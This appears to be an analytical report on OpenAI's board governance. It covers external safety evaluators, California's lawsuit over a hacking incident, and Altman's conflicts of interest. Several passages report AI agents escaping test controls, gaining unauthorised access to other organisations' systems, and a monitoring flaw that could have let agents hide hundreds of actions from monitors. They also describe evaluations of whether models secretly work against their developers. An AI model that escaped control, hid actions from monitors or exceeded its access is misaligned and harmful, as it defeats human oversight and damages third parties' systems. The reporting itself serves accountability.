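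According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators found several new weaknesses in three weeks, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

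Altman's promise in September went further. After Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators, he said OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them.
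- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish what it finds.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, thinks this falls well short of Altman's promise. She said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators have narrow assignments and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

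Apollo's agreement with OpenAI requires it to involve the company before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts its team but is not on a pre-approved list. So an engineer who disagreed with the advice to continue a test could not discuss it confidentially with Apollo unless she was already on the list. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

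None of the Apollo terms that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sends disputes to the SSC. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

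Apollo can therefore embarrass OpenAI in public, which is a sanction and an improvement on the terms of the July trial. But oversight would be better if the SSC settled these disputes. In a listed American company, the outside auditor reports to the board's audit committee, so managers do not have the final say on criticism of their own accounts. A similar arrangement at OpenAI would bring disagreements to the directors before publication and give the SSC technical help from people who do not work for Altman.

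Commentators disagree about why OpenAI let the evaluators in. thezvi credits the company with acting when nobody was forcing it to, while ITPro's view is that political pressure forced it to act. Neither account credits the directors. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement it had signed in September. The law didn't require OpenAI to accept the evaluators, but Anthropic's pledge and the accord had both made it awkward to refuse them.

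### California's lawsuit

State officials had been pressing OpenAI for months. A coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The states asked the company to protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct, and to stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could show the work was safe. At the end of September, California subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a formal investigation, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

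California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, about a year after agreeing not to oppose its restructuring. In the complaint, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company meanwhile assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight.

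OpenAI itself reported the more than 80 losses of control, and IBTimes UK cautions that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details about all of them, so it is unclear how many were serious.

The lawsuit names the OpenAI Foundation as well as the company. The nonprofit can be held responsible for what its subsidiary does, but being named in a lawsuit is not a finding about the directors. The complaint's introduction calls both corporations "OpenAI" and doesn't separate what the Foundation should have done from what the company did.

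Bonta's two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, not for breach of the restructuring agreements. He may have chosen them because they are easier to prove. To show that directors broke the mission-only rule, he might need evidence of what they considered when making a decision. He doesn't need to know what any director thought to argue that OpenAI misled the public and endangered other people's computers. The absence of a breach claim is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI kept its promises about the SSC.

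Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, including monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. He also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court separately counted misleading statements to many customers. Still, court-ordered monitoring would probably affect OpenAI more than the fines, and the SSC could have demanded that monitoring itself.

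OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, which supports his point. Bonta had said in September that he was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Not For Private Gain, however, considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious in scope, sophistication and impact. The incidents at other labs also suggest that better governance at OpenAI alone might not have prevented the problem.

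On the day Bonta sued, his office also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI's employees could therefore warn the state without going through a manager.

### Did the directors act in private?

The best defence of the board is that the SSC works confidentially. The public learned of its two formal requests to delay models only from Kolter's testimony, so an active committee could leave as little public record as an idle one. The directors may have insisted on the August pause, set conditions for ending it and pressed managers to publish their technical report. Once California opened a formal investigation, OpenAI's lawyers also had reason to keep directors from discussing their work.

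Managers are also unlikely to have twice paused valuable training, while considering a stock market listing, without telling the board. The directors probably at least knew about the pauses and went along with them. That would show that they didn't block caution, but not that they forced it on Altman.

The case against the board is that managers' interests and outside pressure explain every visible safety measure. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI did. Altman promised to use evaluators only after Anthropic had, and OpenAI linked its agreements with evaluators to a White House accord. Even Christiano's appointment filled a seat that the attorneys general had required.

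OpenAI also had a good opportunity to credit the SSC when California accused it of testing dangerous models without proper oversight. The Associated Press reports that Pusateri instead cited technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. His press statement was short, so the omission doesn't prove that the committee was idle. But if directors had overruled managers on safety, saying so would have been a strong answer to the accusation.

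Confidentiality is a better defence of the board's conduct after the attack than before it. Before July, either the SSC did not hear about the escapes, which means the reporting system failed, or it did hear and the tests continued. The directors could reasonably have left the May messages to staff. If the SSC knew what had happened by July, it is harder to defend letting staff decide whether to resume testing. The evidence weakly suggests that managers led the response after the attack.

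Bonta's lawsuit could settle some of this. If the case goes far enough, his lawyers can seek the SSC's minutes and question Kolter under oath about when he first heard of an escape and what he asked managers to do.

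## How has the board dealt with Altman's outside investments, pay and candour?

The board has to oversee Altman's own finances itself because every manager at OpenAI reports to him, whereas part-time directors can reasonably leave managers to handle most of the response when agents escape from a test. Some of the directors who dismissed him in 2023 thought they knew too little about his investments to judge whose interests he was serving. The rebuilt board seems to know more, and OpenAI has since turned down a large investment that he asked it to make in a company he partly owns. It is not publicly known whether any director was involved in the refusal.

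### Why his investments are a problem

Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator before he ran OpenAI, owns no OpenAI shares directly but has personally invested in hundreds of young companies. In May 2026, Musk's lawyer showed the court in *Musk v. Altman* a list of nine of these companies that had done business with OpenAI. According to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), Altman's holdings in the nine were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025. The largest was about $1.7 billion in Helion, which is trying to build a nuclear fusion power plant. He also held $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on anti-ageing drugs.

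The Wall Street Journal reported in an April 2026 investigation of Altman's dealings, republished by Mint, that boards of listed companies typically bar top executives from large stakes in outside ventures and pay them partly in shares so that they gain when the company does. American securities rules also require listed companies to disclose deals worth more than $120,000 in which an executive has a material interest, and stock exchanges expect independent directors to review such deals. OpenAI is unlisted, so its directors have to set most of these limits themselves.

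Altman's stake in Helion shows how large the conflict can be. It was worth about $1.65 billion when Helion was valued at $5.4 billion, so he owned roughly 31%. In early 2026, he proposed that OpenAI put about $500 million into a $1 billion funding round that would have valued Helion at around $35 billion. If that valuation included the new money and Altman invested nothing more, his stake would have been worth about $10.4 billion, a paper gain of more than $8 billion. If Helion later failed, OpenAI could lose its $500 million, and Altman would bear none of that loss as a shareholder.

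Giving him OpenAI shares would hardly have changed this calculation. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, held 3.6% of the company's main class of shares before its stock market listing. With the same stake in OpenAI, Altman would have borne $18 million of a $500 million loss. Shares give a chief executive a reason to want the company to do well, but the company still needs someone who can refuse him a particular deal.

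The Journal reported that Altman has pledged his start-up shares as collateral for a line of credit at JPMorgan and uses the credit to invest in other companies. A lender can usually ask for more collateral when the pledged assets lose value, so Altman may have a reason to care about the start-ups' valuations even when he has no plan to sell.

### What the board promised

After Altman's return, the rebuilt board said it had created an audit committee to review possible conflicts of interest among directors and officers, including him. It also adopted a stronger conflict policy but has never disclosed the details. Outsiders therefore don't know whether Altman needs permission to invest in a company that might sell to OpenAI, or when he has to step aside.

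Taylor testified in May 2026 that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies, according to *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI's IPO* (Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin, 2026). If Taylor is right, the board has fixed the problem its predecessors complained about, but directors who know about a conflict still have to decide what to do about it.

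This table lists the best-documented cases, drawn from the Journal's investigation and from Reuters and GeekWire reports of the trial. "Not public" in the fourth column means nobody has said which directors or managers made the decision.

| Deal | Altman's interest | His part in it | Who decided for OpenAI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helion power agreement, 2024 | About a third of Helion; chair of its board | Suggested working with Helion in 2022; says he was recused in 2024 | Not public | Signed |
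| Investment in Helion, 2026 | About a third of Helion | Proposed it | Not public | Refused |
| Helion power agreement, 2026 | About a third of Helion | Says he did not know the details | Not public | Signed |
| Reddit data deal, 2024 | More than $600 million in shares, since sold | Negotiated it | The board was to approve the final terms | Signed |
| Stoke Space, 2025–2026 | Shares held through his family office | Made the approach | Not public | No deal known |
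| Merge Labs, 2026 | Helped start it and sits on its board; owns no shares, according to his spokesperson | Not public | Not public | OpenAI invested |
| Cerebras computing deal | Shares worth $3.2 million | Not public | Not public | Signed |

### Helion and the meaning of "recused"

Altman testified that he did not sign the 2024 agreement between OpenAI and Helion and was "recused from it on both sides". Asked what his recusal covered, he said it was "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported.

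That definition allowed Altman to do a lot before the final decision. He testified that in late 2022 he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and had vouched for it as a good deal. In 2026 he proposed the $500 million investment himself. His employees then had to assess a company in which their chief executive held much of his wealth, which made some of them nervous. According to the Journal, some stayed out of a Slack channel about the investment because they feared their messages might end up in court.

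The employees who considered the request also doubted Helion's technology. Helion had expected that in 2024 its latest machine would produce more electricity than it consumed, but it missed that date. OpenAI turned the investment down. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that someone constrained Altman, since he had proposed the investment and stood to gain billions from it. The audit committee may have stopped it, which is what the board said it had created the committee to do. Or OpenAI's finance staff may have persuaded Altman to drop it without a director getting involved.

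OpenAI still signed an agreement that was valuable to Helion. It gives OpenAI the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of fusion power by 2035, and Helion has cited it in talks with investors. Helion was by then trying to raise $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion, in a round led by Thrive Capital, also a large investor in OpenAI. On the same assumptions as before, Altman's stake would be worth about $4.5 billion at that valuation, nearly three times the value listed in the court document.

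A right to buy electricity from Helion may be sensible for OpenAI, which needs enormous amounts of power, and may cost little if Helion never produces any. Altman testified that OpenAI has not yet bought or received power from the company. But OpenAI has not published the price or explained how it compared Helion with other suppliers. An audit committee with its own energy adviser could have made that comparison, and publishing a short account of it would have answered most of the criticism.

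Altman left Helion's board in March 2026, writing that it was difficult to sit on both boards as the companies explored working together "at significant scale". He had chaired it since 2015, including when OpenAI signed the 2024 agreement. He testified that securing energy and computing power takes "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI, so stepping aside from decisions about Helion keeps him out of matters close to the centre of his job. There is no sign that OpenAI's directors made him leave Helion's board or have asked him to sell his shares.

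One dealing involving Helion may have fallen outside any recusal at OpenAI. The Journal reported, citing a person familiar with the talks, that while SoftBank was negotiating its 2025 investment in OpenAI, Altman asked it to invest in Helion too. SoftBank did, and its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the deal personally. There is no public evidence that either investment depended on the other. Still, an investor bargaining with OpenAI might hope to get better terms by helping Altman's own company, and a strict conflict policy would require him to ask the board before approaching such an investor. It is not publicly known whether the directors knew about his request.

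### Reddit, Stoke Space and smaller holdings

In the Reddit case, the board apparently knew about Altman's conflict and accepted it. In May 2024, OpenAI agreed to a deal for Reddit's data, reportedly worth $200 million. Altman's Reddit shares had been worth more than $600 million when the company went public that year. He testified that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he had the most context.

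Altman called this arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal" because other people were in the room and the board would approve the final terms. Most people would not describe a lead negotiator as recused. A negotiator decides what to ask for and concede, so the directors could approve or reject only the terms Altman brought them. They may have had good reasons for the arrangement. If Reddit was threatening to sue, a quick settlement by someone who knew both companies could have saved OpenAI money. But a director without shares in Reddit could have led the talks and asked Altman for information.

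Stoke Space, a rocket company, is a clearer case of Altman acting on his own initiative. In the summer of 2025 he approached the company about building data centres in space with OpenAI, and proposed that OpenAI buy it or take a controlling stake. His husband had invested in it through a fund that is now their family office. People close to OpenAI told the Journal in December that talks were no longer active, though discussions of a smaller launch agreement continued in 2026. Altman's motive may not have been financial, because a rocket company would also have put him in competition with Musk's SpaceX. It is not known whether the directors knew of the idea before journalists asked about it.

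Altman's conflict of interest in the Cerebras deal is probably less serious than it looks. Reuters puts OpenAI's computing contract with Cerebras at $10 billion and his stake in the company at $3.2 million, a tiny part of his fortune. But D'Angelo also owns Cerebras shares, so two OpenAI directors had a reason to step aside from any vote on the deal, and OpenAI has not said whether they did.

Handing a decision to the next most senior manager would not always remove the conflict of interest either. The House Oversight Committee (2026) notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds a share of Altman's family fund and stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed. If Altman left a deal with one of those start-ups to Brockman, Brockman would also have a financial interest in it.

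### The large computing commitments

OpenAI's most expensive decisions are its contracts for computing power. In a letter to the company, Senator Warren criticised its "speculative, debt-based industry partnerships" and circular spending, in which suppliers finance OpenAI, which then pays them. She feared these deals could put the wider economy at risk.

OpenAI has not published a list of the commitments its directors approved, or any vote on them. Contracts this large would normally go to the board, so the directors very likely saw them. Outsiders would need to know whether the board approved a total in advance or considered each contract after Altman had negotiated it. If he announces a deal before the board considers it, the directors cannot reject it without publicly embarrassing OpenAI and its partner.

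The rebuilt board may be firmer with Altman about money than about anything else. The columnist Parmy Olson argues in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* (2026) that the new directors put more pressure on the company to deliver returns to investors and may nudge Altman towards restraint. She also sees "little chance of another dramatic termination". A board that cut Altman's spending to please investors would be constraining him, though not necessarily to protect the mission.

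### His pay and the question of equity

OpenAI paid Altman $66,000 in 2024, according to the Journal. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* gives his salary as about $76,000. Either amount is trivial for someone with his investments, so the board can't discipline him financially, as directors of most large companies can by withholding an executive's bonus or cancelling unvested shares. It can still refuse his proposals or dismiss him.

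The low pay goes back to OpenAI's origins as a nonprofit. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he ran the company "because I love it", and his lack of shares seemed to show that he would not sacrifice the mission for money. In September 2024, while a restructuring was under discussion, Taylor said the board had talked about giving Altman equity but had not discussed a specific figure. The restructuring went through a year later without giving him any.

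Altman told Vanity Fair, in an interview published in October 2026, that turning down shares was a mistake and had become a "big trust-destroying thing" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). In November he said at a New York Times conference that he should have listened to Brockman, who had urged him to take equity. Brockman's stake was worth nearly $30 billion earlier in the year. The board does not appear to have announced any plan to give Altman shares.

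A grant of 1% of OpenAI would be worth $12.5 billion at the November valuation of $1.25 trillion. If the company issued new shares for it, the Foundation would bear about 22% of the cost, or $2.8 billion. In return, the directors could require Altman to sell his stakes in OpenAI's suppliers before receiving any shares, and then to earn the shares over many years under safety conditions. These terms would give the directors the milder penalty they now lack.

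An equity grant would also tie Altman's wealth to the share price, which the board has reason to worry about given OpenAI's mission. Altman told Vanity Fair that OpenAI would put its mission first after a listing even if the shares fell a lot, but that is easier to promise while he owns almost none of them.

Altman has a very small indirect stake in OpenAI, which he described to Vanity Fair as a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator. The stake is probably too small to affect his decisions, but it became an issue of candour because he had told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. Tech Brew reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested this had misled the senators. Altman's statement was true of direct ownership, and many people would describe such a remote interest that way, but a more careful witness would have mentioned it.

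### The New Yorker investigation

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an article in The New Yorker about whether Altman could be trusted. They drew on memos by Altman's former colleagues Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the article's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

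Much of Farrow and Marantz's article concerns what earlier directors did not know. In one episode, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, an employee stopped Tasha McCauley as she left a board meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned it in hours of briefing. The article also describes an old pact under which Altman would resign if Brockman and Sutskever both asked him to. The board was alarmed when it found out, because deciding whether Altman stayed was its job.

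The most awkward part of the article for the rebuilt board concerns the WilmerHale review, which the board relied on when it gave Altman his seat back. According to the article, the review produced no written report. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had been briefed on it orally. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie".

Even if Altman is right, an oral briefing is a poor basis for supervising him. Taylor and D'Angelo are the only current directors who were on the board during the review. Apart from Altman himself, the other eight have no report to consult when a new accusation resembles an old one. thezvi is right that the missing report makes the review's conclusions hard to trust, though he goes too far in calling such an extensive investigation "mostly fake". Unnamed board members told Farrow and Marantz that doubts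 about the review might create "a need for another investigation", but the board does not appear to have announced one.

### What former colleagues said under oath

A month later, several of the same people testified in *Musk v. Altman*. Toner said in a video deposition that the 2023 board had acted on a "pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and "his resistance of board oversight" (CBS News, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk*, 2026). She also testified that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Sutskever testified that he had spent months gathering evidence before the dismissal (Gold and Delouya, *There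 was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, 2026).

Molo told Altman that seven former OpenAI officials had called him untrustworthy, and quoted a former director's phrase, "toxic culture of lying", DW reported. Altman answered that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He said of his dismissal that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

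These witnesses had reasons to be critical of Altman. Toner and McCauley, for instance, had lost their board seats. Musk's lawyers also chose which passages to emphasise, and Altman's lawyers complained of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". The verdict did not settle whom to believe, but Murati and Sutskever had both worked closely with Altman, and Sutskever had less reason than the others to justify the dismissal because he later regretted his part in it.

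The testimony mostly concerns events before the rebuilt board existed, so it can't show that Altman has misled the present directors. But they have been warned, in public and under oath, that he withheld important information from their predecessors.

### Taylor's support and the question of a successor

Taylor has defended Altman throughout. He told the Journal in April that he saw every day why Altman was "so uniquely qualified to be leading this company". The next month he testified about Altman's openness. He presumably knows far more about Altman's disclosures than any journalist, and he would take a serious risk by lying under oath.

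But Taylor's public praise of Altman would have sounded much the same whatever he told him in private. The Journal reported that some shareholders had privately begun to doubt whether Altman should lead OpenAI through a listing, and had suggested Taylor as his successor. OpenAI's leaders and largest investors said they supported Altman. If Taylor had sounded less than warm, the press would have treated it as the start of a campaign for the job.

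In the bargaining model, a board has more power over a chief executive when it has a plausible successor. OpenAI's board has at least one candidate in Taylor, who has run a large listed company as co-chief executive of Salesforce. Choosing him would be awkward, because he chairs the board that would dismiss Altman and would have to recuse himself from the decision.

OpenAI has fewer internal candidates to succeed Altman than it once did. Brad Lightcap, a former chief operating officer, left in August 2026 after eight years, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left within days of him. Mint's *OpenAI leadership exits* reported that Fidji Simo, the former director who ran the applications business, had stepped back because of illness. Brockman said he and Altman were each "a constant". OpenAI has not published a succession plan, though few companies do.

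Outsiders have asked for the facts the board has kept private. On 8 May 2026, the House Oversight Committee asked Altman for a briefing and documents about the audit committee and OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies. That month, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to scrutinise OpenAI's documents before the company listed.

### Satisfied directors, or directors with little choice?

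The directors may have concluded from the facts that Altman is fit to lead. They have worked with him for longer than the outside directors of 2023 did after Sutskever's first warnings, and they can see contracts and disclosures that the public cannot. The Helion refusal fits this view, as does the board's decision to keep final approval of the Reddit terms. If so, the directors have dealt with his conflicts one at a time and found nothing that justified removing him.

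The other possibility is that the directors can do little to restrain Altman because investors value him so highly. OpenAI's largest backers credit him with its success, two-thirds of the nonemployee directors must reportedly agree to dismiss him, and most employees nearly left after the last attempt. The directors might avoid an investigation because they could not act on a bad result.

Steps well short of dismissal can help decide between these accounts. The directors could publish the conflict policy, keep Altman out of deals with his own companies from the start, or commission a written review of the accusations. Satisfied directors would lose little by taking these steps and would reassure future shareholders, while directors who felt unable to dismiss him would have even more reason to want such limits. There is little public sign of any of them, apart from Altman's resignation from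 Helion's board, which he presented as his own choice. This suggests that the board trusts Altman and has not tried hard to check whether it should.

The April reports of unhappy shareholders also suggest that Altman is less secure than he looks. If large investors wanted a different leader for a listed company, the directors could replace him without repeating the backlash of 2023. OpenAI filed preliminary listing paperwork in June (AP, 2026) and still plans to list, though not in 2026. The board's room to act therefore depends heavily on how investors think the business is doing. The directors would find it hardest to remove Altman in a year of excellent results, even if he had misled them about safety.
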